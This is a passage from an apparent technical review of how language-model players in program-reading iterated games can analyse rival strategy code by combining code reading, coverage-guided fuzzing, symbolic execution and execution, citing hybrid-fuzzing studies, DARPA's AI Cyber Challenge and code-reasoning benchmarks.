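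A player can restrict the comparison with tit-for-tat in the same way, to histories in which the player has defected at most once. For a 200-round match, this takes 200 test matches, one without a defection and one for a defection in each of the first 199 rounds. Allowing up to two defections takes 19,901 matches, or about four million moves from each program. That check would catch the variant from the previous section that defects in round 50 when the player's only defections came in rounds 7 and 31. It would also reject tit-for-two-tats after one match with a single defection, so a player who wants to accept forgiving rivals has to decide which differences to allow.

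## The case for combining reading, fuzzing and symbolic execution

The case for combining these methods is that they rarely fail on the same programs. A language model can read a condition correctly and then get the arithmetic wrong. Running the program gets the arithmetic right but reveals nothing about the branches it didn't take. A solver can find an input that a billion random tests would miss, but it can't work backwards through a hash. On this view, a language model should direct the tools rather than replace them, deciding what is worth looking for and handing each question to whichever tool can answer it exactly.

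Software testers have combined fuzzing with symbolic execution for years and have recently added language models. The available measurements of how well the combination works concern bugs in ordinary software, not game strategies.

### How coverage-guided fuzzing works

A fuzzer that chose inputs purely at random would spend most of its time repeating itself. Meng, Duck and Roychoudhury (2024), in *Large Language Model assisted Hybrid Fuzzing*, describe the usual improvement as a biased random search, in which the fuzzer uses a record of the code each run reached. It works like this:

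1. The tester supplies a few seed inputs.
2. The fuzzer picks one and changes it at random, for example by flipping a bit or inserting some bytes.
3. It runs the program on the changed input and records which branches the run took.
4. If the run reached new code, the fuzzer keeps the input as another seed. Otherwise it discards the input.
5. A separate check looks at every run for the behaviour the tester wants to find, usually a crash.
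6. The fuzzer returns to step 2 and continues until time runs out.

A fuzzer gets through nested conditions much faster if it keeps the inputs that reach new code. Suppose a strategy has 20 nested `if` statements, each checking one of the player's first 20 moves. Random histories would take about a million attempts (2²⁰) to pass them all. A fuzzer that always mutates its deepest input, flipping one of the 20 moves at a time, needs about 200. Roughly ten moves are wrong at the start, and flipping the first wrong one takes 20 attempts on average. That flip reaches the next `if`, so the fuzzer keeps the new input as a seed.

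If the strategy instead compares all 20 moves with a stored list in a single `if`, a history with 19 correct moves reaches no more code than one with none. The fuzzer then has no guidance and again needs a million attempts. Meng and colleagues describe such equality checks as the typical place where fuzzers get stuck.

### Histories and opponent programs as inputs

When the target is a strategy that ignores source code, the inputs are histories. The fuzzer can flip a move, lengthen or shorten the list, or join the start of one history to the end of another. If the rival's function also receives its own past moves, the fuzzer should generate only the player's moves and let the rival's function produce its own moves round by round. Otherwise many test inputs will describe matches that could not happen.

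When the rival reads source code, the fuzzer's inputs are opponent programs. Random text edits mostly produce programs that don't parse, so the edits have to follow the language's syntax, for instance by renaming a variable, changing a constant or swapping the two moves a program can return. A language model can also write new opponents from scratch, such as a program that always defects but contains a word the rival searches for.

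The check in step 5 also has to be adapted. A crash is obvious, but a bad move looks like any other move, so the player has to define in advance which behaviour to look for. The check could be "returns D to a player who has never defected" or "makes a different move from tit-for-tat". If the rival reads source code, the player can test whether adding a comment to the program it reads changes the rival's move.

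### The combined procedure

Here is one way to put the methods together:

```text
Given: the rival's source, the player's planned program,
       the behaviour to look for, and a budget

1  Model:    read the source, list every condition that could change
             the rival's move, and predict the move on each side of it
2  Model:    write histories or stand-in opponents that should trigger
             each condition; add the player's planned program, or the
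             histories it expects to produce
3  Sandbox:  run the rival on every input; record moves and branches
4  Fuzzer:   mutate the inputs for a fixed number of runs; keep those
             that reach new branches or show the behaviour
5  Model:    compare the moves with the predictions and read the
             coverage report
6  Solver:   look for an input for each unreached branch
               input found       -> run it in the sandbox
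               none can exist    -> mark the branch unreachable
               no answer in time -> mark the branch unsettled
7  Model:    correct its account of the rival; list any new conditions
8  If budget remains and steps 3 to 7 found anything new, go to step 2
9  Report the moves with the inputs that produced them, the unreachable
   branches, and every branch that no input reached
```

Running the program tests the model's predictions from step 1. If the model expected D on some history and the program returned C, the model has misread the code, and the trace of that run shows where. The run in step 6 likewise checks any input that the solver returns, but no step checks a result that no such input exists.

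The list of unreached branches matters as much as the findings, because without it a player may assume that finding no bad behaviour means the rival has none.

### A worked example

The following strategy for a 200-round match has an ordinary branch, a rare numerical condition and a hash condition:

```python
import hashlib

def three_conditions(opp_moves):
    if opp_moves[-1:] == ["D"]:
        return "D"
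    odd = opp_moves[0::2].count("D")     # defections in rounds 1, 3, 5, ...
    even = opp_moves[1::2].count("D")    # defections in rounds 2, 4, 6, ...
    if len(opp_moves) == 150 and 17 * odd + 23 * even == 412:
        return "D"
    digest = hashlib.sha256("".join(opp_moves).encode()).hexdigest()
    if digest == STORED_DIGEST:          # a constant of 64 digits
        return "D"
    return "C"
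```

Suppose the player plans to cooperate throughout. In step 1 the model lists the three conditions. In step 2 it writes a few short histories, adds the 200 histories the plan would produce (0 to 199 cooperations), and tries to satisfy the numerical condition. A good model may solve the equation unaided. Suppose this one makes a mistake and writes a history of 150 moves with 9 defections in odd rounds and 11 in even rounds, which gives 406 instead of 412.

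The runs in step 3 confirm that the rival defects after a defection. The rival also returned C on all 200 planned histories, so we already know that a steady cooperator can expect C. On the numerical condition, the model predicted D but the run returned C.

Fuzzing in step 4 reaches the first branch at once, because half of all random histories end in a defection. It has practically no chance of reaching the second, because only about one in 4 × 10²¹ random 150-move histories satisfies the condition and the fuzzer gets no feedback from near misses. The coverage report in step 5 therefore lists two lines that no input has reached.

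In step 6 the solver looks for whole numbers that satisfy 17 × odd + 23 × even = 412, and the only solution is odd = 8 and even = 12. The model turns this into a history by defecting in rounds 1 to 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 and cooperating in the rest. When the sandbox runs this history, the rival defects in round 151.

| Step | Defects after a defection | Numerical condition | Stored digest |
|---|---|---|---|
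| Reading | Finds the rule | Finds the rule, but not a correct input | Finds the rule, but no input |
| Model's own inputs | Confirm it | Miss by 6 | Find nothing |
| Fuzzing | Confirms it | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
| Solver | Not needed | Finds an input, which a run confirms | Finds nothing |
| Final report | Confirmed | Confirmed | Not reached |

No step finds a history that matches the digest, and there may not be one. A match of 200 rounds has about 2²⁰⁰ possible histories, and SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible digests. If the author stored an arbitrary digest, the chance that any history matches it is about 1 in 7 × 10¹⁶. A hostile author would store the digest of a history that an opponent is likely to produce. The model can check for this by running the rival on the histories that common strategies would produce. The tests already include the player's own planned histories.

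### Evidence from hybrid fuzzers

A hybrid fuzzer uses symbolic or concolic execution when fuzzing gets stuck. Meng and colleagues built one, HyLLfuzz, that uses a language model in place of the solver. After 90 seconds without a new path, HyLLfuzz picks a condition for which the inputs so far have reached only one side. It runs an input that reaches the condition, cuts the source code down to the statements that affect it, and prompts OpenAI's GPT-4o to change the input so that the condition goes the other way. The fuzzer runs the new input and keeps it as a seed if it reaches new code.

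They ran it on six C programs that process text, for 24 hours and ten times each. All the tools in the comparison use the same basic fuzzer, AFL, and QSYM and Intriguer are conventional hybrids that rely on solvers. These are the average numbers of branches reached:

| Program | AFL alone | QSYM | Intriguer | HyLLfuzz | HyLLfuzz's gain over AFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| as-new (assembler) | 4,640 | 4,832 | 5,640 | 8,145 | 76% |
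| cflow (code analysis) | 1,141 | 1,153 | 1,194 | 1,238 | 8% |
| cJSON (JSON parser) | 343 | 344 | 347 | 372 | 8% |
| cxxfilt (name decoder) | 1,763 | 1,951 | 2,039 | 2,448 | 39% |
| libxml2 (XML parser) | 2,819 | 3,092 | 3,164 | 6,812 | 142% |
| MuJS (JavaScript interpreter) | 1,907 | 2,096 | 2,078 | 3,666 | 92% |

The average gain over AFL was 61%, against about 6% for QSYM and 11% for Intriguer. Part of the gap may come from the seeds, which were random inputs that Meng and colleagues made by hand. AFL would probably have done better on libxml2 with real XML files as seeds. About 13% of GPT-4o's inputs reached new code, compared with 9% of Intriguer's and 22% of QSYM's. GPT-4o was much faster, however, taking a median of 5 seconds per attempt against 21 for Intriguer and 95 for QSYM.

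Another test of HyLLfuzz used a planted bug in Jenkins, a Java program for automating software builds. To trigger it, an input must contain the text "x-evil-backdoor" and a second value whose SHA-256 digest equals that of the phrase "breakin the law". No solver can reverse the hash, but the phrase is in the source code, so a model that reads the code can copy it. This doesn't work if the author stores only the digest, as in the worked example.

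Other systems use the model differently. The fuzzer in *Directed Greybox Fuzzing via Large Language Model* (2025) targets one chosen place in the code, as a player would after spotting a suspicious `return "D"`. The model writes inputs that should reach that place and a custom way of mutating them. The system triggered 17 of 20 known vulnerabilities, 11 of them in the first minute. *Hybrid Language Processor Fuzzing via LLM-Based Constraint Solving* describes a hybrid fuzzer for programs that take source code as input, such as compilers. A rival that parses its opponent's source is a small program of this kind. The hybrid found 52 bugs in nine language processors, five times as many as the next-best fuzzer.

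The results closest to game strategies come from *ConcoLixir* (2026), which combines a model with concolic execution for Python. The model supplies realistic inputs, and the concolic tool runs them, collects the conditions and explores variations. The table shows the average percentage of lines reached in five of the eight categories of test function, and overall:

| Kind of function | Combination | Concolic execution alone | Model's inputs alone |
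|---|---|---|---|
| Purely numerical | 95.6 | 100.0 | 93.0 |
| Calls to library code | 94.6 | 66.9 | 82.4 |
| Complex data structures | 82.2 | 54.0 | 54.9 |
| Long chains of dependent conditions | 95.8 | 89.7 | 86.4 |
| Conditions that are hard for solvers | 97.8 | 82.9 | 93.6 |
| All eight categories | 93.2 | 84.6 | 81.7 |

The overall advantage over concolic execution alone falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.065). Concolic execution did better without the model on numerical functions, which include strategies that only count moves. A player facing such a strategy may do best to send it straight to the solver.

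*Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration* (2026) reports a similar gain in Java. After an hour, the guided tool had covered 91.3% of branches in a set of synthetic programs, compared with 75.6% for the unguided one. On a financial application, the figures were 85.7% and 62.3%. Guidance also cut solver timeouts from 1,234 to 245.

These are mostly developers' measurements of their own tools. *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (2026), a literature review, mentions independent comparisons that found early coverage gains from models but also limits to the models' reliability.

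### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of such combinations was a competition run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours searching real C and Java software, without human help, for vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted. To prove it had found a vulnerability, a system had to submit an input that triggered the flaw. DARPA reports that the systems found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and 18 that nobody had planted.

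Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the final afterwards and measured what fuzzing could have done by itself. They ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer for up to six hours on each test program that led to a planted vulnerability, three times over, and counted everything it found:

| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted vulnerabilities | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Fuzzing alone found | 30 | 4 | 34 |
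| Fuzzing missed, but at least one team found | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Neither found | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The comparison favours the fuzzer, because the teams had to search all the test programs and the fuzzer ran only on the right ones. But the 22 is a combined total for all the teams. Individually, six of the seven systems found between 7 and 16 vulnerabilities that fuzzing had missed. (DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70 known vulnerabilities instead of 63.)

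Zhang and colleagues credit the language models for most of these extra finds, since few teams had improved their fuzzing in any other way. The models inferred file formats from the code that reads them, and wrote inputs that satisfied text patterns, URL encodings, compression and arithmetic checks. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system also had information about which lines had recently changed, so it could concentrate on them. A player in a game with several meta-rounds can do the same by comparing a rival's new program with the version it has already analysed.

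The two C vulnerabilities that nobody found required an input to pass through several cryptographic steps, such as AES encryption followed by Base64 encoding. Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to small errors that accumulate when a model works through the steps itself, and suggest having a tool check its work. A model can avoid many such errors by writing code to do the calculation. Every team that used models to create seed inputs had them write Python scripts to generate the inputs.

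The final provides much weaker evidence for symbolic execution. Only the winner, Team Atlanta, used concolic execution. It also combined many other techniques and kept scoring throughout, while several other systems broke down. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the team's account of its system, describes a service that sends a recent seed to a language model for mutation whenever the fuzzer has found nothing new for two minutes. The results don't show how much each part contributed.

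They also don't show how much control a model should have. The second-placed team, Trail of Bits, used models only where traditional tools did badly, and scored 219.4 points. Theori, in third place, built its system around autonomous agents and scored 210.7, but would have finished second without its penalty for wrong submissions. The fourth-placed team found 28 vulnerabilities (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, 2025). Zhang and colleagues note that its only additions to standard fuzzing were parallel runs and a large set of model-driven strategies. A later version of that system found 36 of 40 vulnerabilities from the final, including 9 of the 12 hardest (*FuzzingBrain V2*, 2026). By then DARPA was publishing the challenges, so a newer model may have seen some of them in training.

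One argument against elaborate combinations is that every extra component can break, and the final supports it. Several systems crashed, ran out of disk space or stopped submitting, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied fairly ordinary techniques would have finished in the top three. One planted bug caused a crash only on the second run of the same input, so systems that checked each input once threw away a correct answer. That failure could easily recur against a rival that randomises.

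### Whether a model can find the input that reaches a branch

Steps 2 and 6 depend on the model's ability to find an input that meets a condition in the code. *The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability with DexBench, a benchmark of 445 pairs of tasks based on Python programs of 10 to 78 lines, about the size of many game strategies. In the first task of a pair, the model sees a program and an input and must list exactly which lines will run. In the second, it must change the input so that the program takes a particular branch it missed before. Hasanov and colleagues ran each answer to the second task to check it.

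They tested 13 models. The table gives the percentage that five of them solved at the first attempt on the simplest and the most complex programs:

| Model | Simplest: lines predicted | Simplest: branch reached | Simplest: both | Most complex: lines predicted | Most complex: branch reached | Most complex: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.9 | 94.3 | 87.6 | 59.6 | 91.5 | 55.3 |
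| Grok-4 | 85.6 | 93.0 | 79.9 | 55.3 | 93.6 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 89.9 | 81.2 | 73.8 | 36.2 | 83.0 | 29.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4 | 72.1 | 51.0 | 6.4 | 57.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 34.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 46.8 | 0.0 |

Hasanov and colleagues emphasise the last column of each group, arguing that a model which understands a program should manage both tasks. Many models manage only one. On complex programs, the models were much better at finding an input than at predicting every line that would run, partly because one wrong line fails the whole prediction. This difference suits the combined procedure, which needs the model to find inputs but not to predict lines, since a coverage tool lists exactly which lines run.

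Extra attempts also helped. With five tries, GPT-5 Mini reached the branch in 97.0% of the simplest programs and 95.7% of the most complex. A player can allow several tries because running each one shows whether it worked.

These scores are well above the 65.6% that the best model achieved when Wang and colleagues asked for an input that follows a given path exactly. DexBench's task is easier because an input only has to reach one branch and can take any route there. A player looking for a hidden defection also has this easier task.

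Models did better still when they could write a new input instead of changing the one supplied. On programs of medium complexity, GPT-5 Mini's first-attempt score rose from 77.0% to 93.0%. HyLLfuzz instead instructs the model to change a few bytes of an existing input if possible, on the assumption that this is simpler. That may be true of long text files but not of short arguments to a Python function, which are more like histories. It therefore seems best to let the model write histories from scratch in step 2.

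By default, Hasanov and colleagues chose the branch that would lead to the most new code. A hidden defection usually adds very little, often just a single `return` behind a very specific condition. When they chose the branch that added the least code, Grok-4's score fell from 97.6% to 85.7% on the simplest programs but rose from 88.2% to 94.1% on the most complex ones. The programs also come from public benchmarks that models may have seen in training, and none of the branches was written by someone trying to hide it.

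### How far the results carry over to strategies

The best-supported part of the combination is having a model propose an input and then running the program to check it. This worked in C, Java and Python, both in a competition and in developers' own tests. It doesn't require the program to have a bug, so it could also be used to study an opponent's strategy.

The size of the gains doesn't carry over to strategies. HyLLfuzz gained most on programs with thousands of branches and only 8% on the JSON parser, where it reached 372 branches. A typical strategy has far fewer, and ordinary fuzzing will reach most of them in seconds. The combination would be worth using for the few conditions that are left. Histories also have no complicated format, so the models lose one of the main advantages they had in the Cyber Challenge unless the rival reads source code.

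Coverage is also a poorer guide to strategies than to most software. A strategy can look up its move in a table with a thousand entries, and one run will then reach every line while testing a single entry. In *Agentic Fuzzing*, Park and Yun (2026) identify a similar problem in mature software, where logic bugs often give a fuzzer no distinctive feedback. They have an agent study a known bug, look for other places in the code that might share its cause, and write and run a test for each. A player could do the same starting from known tricks, such as defecting in the last round. Park and Yun say the approach is at an early stage.

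The goals also differ, because a security tester succeeds by finding any input that crashes the program, while a player needs to know what the rival will do on the inputs that will actually occur. An unprovoked defection does the player no harm if it happens only on a history that the player will never produce.

No published system appears to apply the full combination to an opponent's program in a game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's models read their rivals' code without a fuzzer or a solver. The agents of Lin and colleagues read the other agent's code and played against it in a sandbox, but their method doesn't search for inputs that the match didn't produce. Allamanis and Yin's loop, in which a model writes a test, sees the result and writes another, comes closest to steps 1 to 5, but they applied it to pairs of ordinary programs. So nobody has measured how many points a player would gain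 from the whole procedure over reading the code and running it a few times.

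## How much running the code raises a model's accuracy

Running a deterministic program correctly on a known input gives the right answer, but people disagree about whether a good reader would have reached the same answer anyway. A player gains little by also running a rival's program if models now read code almost without error, but a run is an easy way to avoid losing points if they still misread one program in ten.

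Output-prediction benchmarks ask a model what a program returns on a given input. Their answer keys, like that of SPARC, the benchmark of iterated strategies, come from running the programs, so running the code could raise a model's score by at most the points it misses when it only reads the code.

### Output prediction since CRUXEval

CRUXEval made output prediction a standard test in 2024. It uses short Python functions written by a language model, and its designers left out arithmetic, a known weakness of language models, to focus on whether a model understands the program. *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand* (Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo had the top score on the CRUXEval leaderboard in October 2024, at 82%.

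Reasoning models later scored above 90% on other short programs. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, tested four of them on 427 Python programs from two collections of programming problems, where the programs average 8 and 12 lines. Each program came with five regular inputs, five edge cases, such as an empty list or a very long one, and two invalid inputs, such as text where the program expects a number. On an invalid input the model had to recognise that the program would fail. These are the percentages of correct answers over both collections, worked out from the published error counts:

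| Model | Regular inputs | Edge cases | Invalid inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 97.7 | 91.1 | 93.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 91.1 | 89.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 87.0 | 94.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.8 | 87.7 | 88.3 |

The best model made one mistake in 43 predictions on regular inputs and one in 11 on edge cases. A player in an iterated game meets both kinds of input. The empty history in round 1 is an edge case, and so is the 199-move history in round 200.

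Abdollahi and colleagues sorted the mistakes into nine kinds. Nearly half of those on regular and edge-case inputs were computation errors, which include miscounting as well as wrong sums. Gemini 2.5 Flash counted 96 items in a list of 100. A strategy that defects once the other player's defections pass some threshold depends on this kind of count. Claude Sonnet 4 failed on a program that computes an MD5 hash, as a reader would on the hash program from the first section. It also misread `range(-11, 0, -1)` as counting from −11 to −1, although a loop over that range never runs. In other cases a model picked the wrong element of a list, took the wrong branch or skipped a statement. Some models traced a program correctly and then copied out the wrong final answer.

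Scores are much lower on code from real projects. Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, collected problems from older benchmarks, including CRUXEval, and from popular Python projects. They measured each problem in nine ways, such as the depth of its nested loops and the number of calls to outside libraries, and split the set into a simpler and a harder half. No problem from the older benchmarks landed in the harder half. They then tested models on 250 problems from each:

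| Model | Simpler programs (% correct) | Harder programs (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.4 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.6 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 75.2 | 41.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.6 | 37.2 |
| CWM | 69.6 | 34.0 |
| Average of ten configurations | 72.29 | 36.13 |

The ten configurations are these five models plus a version of each with reasoning switched off, reduced or not yet trained in. Turning reasoning down lowered the overall scores of the Claude, DeepSeek and GPT models by only two to three points.

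The drop to 36% overstates how hard it is to predict a game strategy's output. Many of the harder programs return a nested object with several fields, and one wrong field or data type makes the whole answer wrong. For example, one model answered with the number 0 where the program returns the text "0". Such mistakes are very unlikely with a strategy, which returns only C or D.

Other mistakes would carry over to reading strategies. Models did worst on nested loops and nested conditions, which are common in strategies. Gemini 3 Pro treated "not a number" as a finite number and so took the wrong side of an `if`. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly worked out how many times a loop would run but started its counter at the wrong value. On a smaller sample, Liu and colleagues asked the models only which branches a run would take. The models got an average of 76% of the branches right in a simpler program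 and 49% in a harder one, about what random guessing would give.

The two studies also differ on which programs are hard. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy falls as complexity rises on all nine of their measures. In Abdollahi and colleagues' sample, the programs that models got wrong had fewer branches on average than those they got right. That sample contains only short programs, so models may fail there more because of a long number or an awkward input than because of the code's structure. The scores aren't directly comparable either. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 94% on one benchmark's regular inputs, while the newer Gemini 3 Pro got 78% on the other's simpler half. A player can't take any of these figures as the accuracy to expect on a rival's program.

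### Code that someone else wrote

A rival's program usually comes from another author, which matters when reading it. In *ReMind*, Gao, Peng and Ren (2025) had GPT-4o mini, two DeepSeek models and OpenAI's o1, at low and high reasoning effort, write programs for the same problems. They kept only the problems that every model had solved correctly, 152 from HumanEval, an older and easier set, and 328 from the newer LiveCodeBench. The versions of each program therefore passed the same tests but were written differently. Each model then traced all the versions, including its own, and got credit for a program only if it predicted the output for every test input, of up to 15.

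| Model | HumanEval, own code (%) | HumanEval, others' code (%) | LiveCodeBench, own code (%) | LiveCodeBench, others' code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 55 | 52 | 42 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86 | 53 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92 | 82 | 57 | 53 |
| o1, low effort | 96 | 84 | 62 | 54 |
| o1, high effort | 97 | 83 | 64 | 58 |

Every model did best on its own code. Gao and colleagues attribute this to familiar style, and they tested this by having each model rewrite the other models' programs in its own style before tracing them. That raised DeepSeek-V3's score on other models' LiveCodeBench programs from 40% to 47%. But a model's rewrite can change what the program does, so a player who relies on one may analyse a program that behaves slightly differently from the opponent's.

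These scores look far worse than Abdollahi and colleagues' because one wrong answer fails the whole program, and the LiveCodeBench programs have 14.6 test inputs on average. If mistakes were independent, o1's 58% on other models' code would mean about 96% accuracy on each prediction. The true figure is lower if mistakes cluster in the same programs.

Some mistakes were very simple. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a function that counts the numbers above 10 whose first and last digits are both odd. When it traced its own function, it took the absolute value of −33 too early and counted it, so it predicted 4 when the function returns 3.

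Gao and colleagues recovered much of the loss without running the programs. One agent rewrites the program, another traces all the versions, and a third compares the traces with a control-flow graph, which ordinary software builds from the code to show which statements can follow which. This raised the average score of o1 at high effort on LiveCodeBench from 59% to 78%. The system still got about one program in five wrong after several model calls, whereas an interpreter runs these programs exactly.

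### Programs in which familiar symbols change meaning

Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, gave models a task that needs no long trace. The model receives the formal rules of a small C-like language and a program written in it, and has to say whether the program will run without error and, if not, which rule it breaks. They used 491 valid programs and five faulty versions of each. Every faulty version had one planted error, such as a division by zero or a `break` outside any loop.

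In two variants, Marinov and colleagues changed the language. One swaps the meanings of familiar operators, so that + subtracts and < means "greater than", and the other replaces operators and keywords with new symbols. The prompt states the changed rules in full. These are the percentages correct for the three strongest models, with the rules in one of two notations:

| Model | Short programs: usual symbols | Short: swapped | Short: new | Long programs: usual symbols | Long: swapped | Long: new |
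|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen (32B) | 98 | 71 | 88 | 90 | 57 | 57 |
| Ministral 3 (14B) | 99 | 78 | 89 | 76 | 51 | 52 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (32B) | 97 | 78 | 68 | 77 | 44 | 29 |

People wrote the short programs, which have a median length of 19 lines, and a fuzzer generated the long ones, which have a median length of 786 lines. Random guessing scores about 17%.

On the short programs, the most common mistake was calling a faulty program valid. Models also found the right problem but cited the wrong rule, as when Qwen 2.5 Coder cited the rule about `break` for a misplaced `continue` in a five-line program. The score counts such answers as failures, so it understates how often the models noticed that something was wrong. On the long programs, models also reported errors in valid code.

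Marinov and colleagues conclude that the models rely on what they learned in training and don't systematically apply the rules they are given. A hostile author can exploit this in Python, which lets a programmer define a class whose `==` or `+` does something unexpected. An interpreter applies the new definition every time. The models in this study were all open-weight, with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may handle changed rules better.

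### Training on execution traces

Execution can help a model during training, while it reasons about a problem, or when it runs the opponent's program itself. A gain in one of these cases is weak evidence of a gain in the others.

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues collected about 300,000 Python functions, ran them on more than 1.5 million inputs in total, and recorded how the variables changed after each line. They trained the small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to reproduce these traces. Before this training, it scored 37.8% on CRUXEval's output-prediction test. Training it on only inputs and final outputs raised the score to 49.3%, while training it to write out the changed variables line by line raised it to 79.7%, close to GPT-4 Turbo's score.

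Another version of the model kept only the current state and updated it one line at a time. It predicted 96.3% of single steps perfectly, but only 73.3% of final outputs. A correct prediction took about 8.3 steps, and 0.963 to the power 8.3 is 0.73, so independent mistakes at each step account for the whole difference.

But a longer program isn't always harder. On functions with nested loops, which took about 74 steps, the same model still got 73.1% right. It also traced a binary counter through 14,055 steps without a mistake, since each step was simple and much like the last. Most failures on CRUXEval came from picking characters out of a text by position or from Python's built-in text functions. A strategy that loops over past moves is closer to the counter, while one that parses its opponent's source code relies on the text operations that caused these failures.

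Training on traces did little to improve the model's ability to write programs. When traces made up a tenth of a general set of code training examples, the share of HumanEval problems the model solved at the first attempt rose only from 56.7% to 58.5%. A player needs to be able to both read and write programs, since it has to write a reply after reading its rival's program.

### An interpreter during reasoning

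A model with a code interpreter can write a short program to settle a calculation and continue from the result. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha et al., 2026) tested three small models this way on mathematical, logical and search puzzles. Qwen3 solved 66.5%, Qwen 2.5 solved 36.2% and Llama 3.1 solved 10.3%, so access to an interpreter doesn't make up for weak reasoning. Another model judged that Qwen3 checked its intermediate results in at least 96% of its responses. It also judged that Qwen3 switched approaches after one failed in 44% of responses, against 9% and 7% for the other two.

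None of these puzzles involves predicting what a given program will do. An interpreter would help with a rival's program if the model used it to count the items in a list or solve an equation in the code. But if the model misreads the program and writes its own imitation, the imitation can contain the same mistake, and running it will reproduce that mistake.

Abdollahi and colleagues came closest to measuring how much running code improves program prediction. For each of 439 cases where a model had made a computation error, they wrote and ran a Python expression for the failed step. They then gave the model the result and the correct part of its reasoning, and asked it to finish. Errors fell to 181, a reduction of almost 59%.

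| Model | Errors before | Errors after receiving the computed value |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 155 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 131 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 71 | 32 |

The experiment makes the tool look more useful than it would be to a model working alone, because a person who already knew the right answer had found the faulty step. The model would first have to suspect that step itself. There was also no control group that tried again from the same point without the computed value, and some answers might have improved anyway. Even with the correct value in the prompt, 181 answers stayed wrong. Some models ignored the value, and others made a new mistake afterwards.

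### Running the program in question

None of these studies gives the same model the same strategy programs with and without the ability to run them. SPARC tested only reading.

A player's task is also harder than an output-prediction benchmark's because the player isn't given the right input. It has to decide what to run, pass the arguments correctly, interpret the result and choose a reply. These steps affect how many of a reader's missing points an agent would gain by running the code.

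### Two predictions for one choice

Even a small error rate matters more when a player has to choose between programs, because it must predict the rival's move against each one. Suppose a player in a one-shot game is considering two programs, one that always defects and one that will cooperate with this rival. If each prediction is right 88% of the time, which is about what o4-mini scored on SPARC, and the errors are independent, the player gets both predictions right 0.88 × 0.88 = 77% of the time, exactly one right 21% of the time, and neither right about 1% of the time.

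With the usual payoffs, the cooperative program is the better choice only if the rival defects against the defector and cooperates with the cooperator. A player who acts on its predictions does as follows against each possible rival:

| Rival's move against the defector | Rival's move against the cooperator | Better choice | Chance of choosing it | Average payoff | Payoff without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
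| C | C | Defector | 89% | 4.79 | 5 |
| C | D | Defector | 99% | 4.93 | 5 |
| D | D | Defector | 89% | 0.89 | 1 |
| D | C | Cooperator | 77% | 2.55 | 3 |

The loss is largest, at 0.45 points, against the rival in the last row, which rewards cooperation and punishes defection. Reading source code is supposed to be useful against this rival in particular. The player chooses correctly against it only if both predictions are right, while some errors do no harm against the other rivals.

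If the rival is deterministic and its code is final, running it once against each program removes the loss. Running it against one program and predicting the other result by reading the code gives an average of 2.76, which recovers only about half of the loss. A reader who predicts each result with 88% accuracy would get all five predictions right only 53% of the time when comparing five candidates.

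Independence is an assumption, but Abdollahi and colleagues' figures suggest that it roughly holds when a model predicts one program's response to several inputs. Here the rival is the program and the player's two candidates are the inputs. On the edge cases, o4-mini made 191 mistakes over 427 programs with five inputs each. If the mistakes had been independent, about 160 programs would have had at least one. The actual number was 145, so the mistakes clustered only slightly. Whether or not the mistakes are independent, a model that is right 88% of the time on each prediction gets both right between 76% and 88% of the time.

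### Mistakes that a run doesn't correct

Running code gives the correct output for the program and inputs the model chose, but the model may have chosen the wrong ones. Many strategy functions take two lists, the program's own past moves and the other player's. Suppose the rival plays tit-for-tat, it has cooperated three times, and the player has just defected. The function returns D if the lists are in the right order and C if they are swapped, and nothing in the output reveals the mistake. The same problem arises if the model runs last round's version of the rival, or runs the rival on a draft that the player later edits.

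The model can also misread the result. Some programs return 0 and 1 instead of C and D, and a model that wrongly assumes 1 means "cooperate" will reverse every prediction. Even after the model received a correct value, 181 of its answers stayed wrong.

Running a program shows only how it behaves on the inputs tried. Access to execution could lower accuracy on questions about all inputs if the model stops reading the code after a few reassuring outputs. These studies don't test for that.

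### A test that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would test the same model on the same strategy programs under three conditions. In the first, the model only reads the programs. In the second, it also has an interpreter for its own calculations but may not run the rival's code. In the third, it may run the rival's code as well. The programs should be new, so that the model can't recognise them from a public library. People and other models should write them, since models trace their own code best. Some programs should count moves over long histories or parse source code, because these operations caused many of the errors above.

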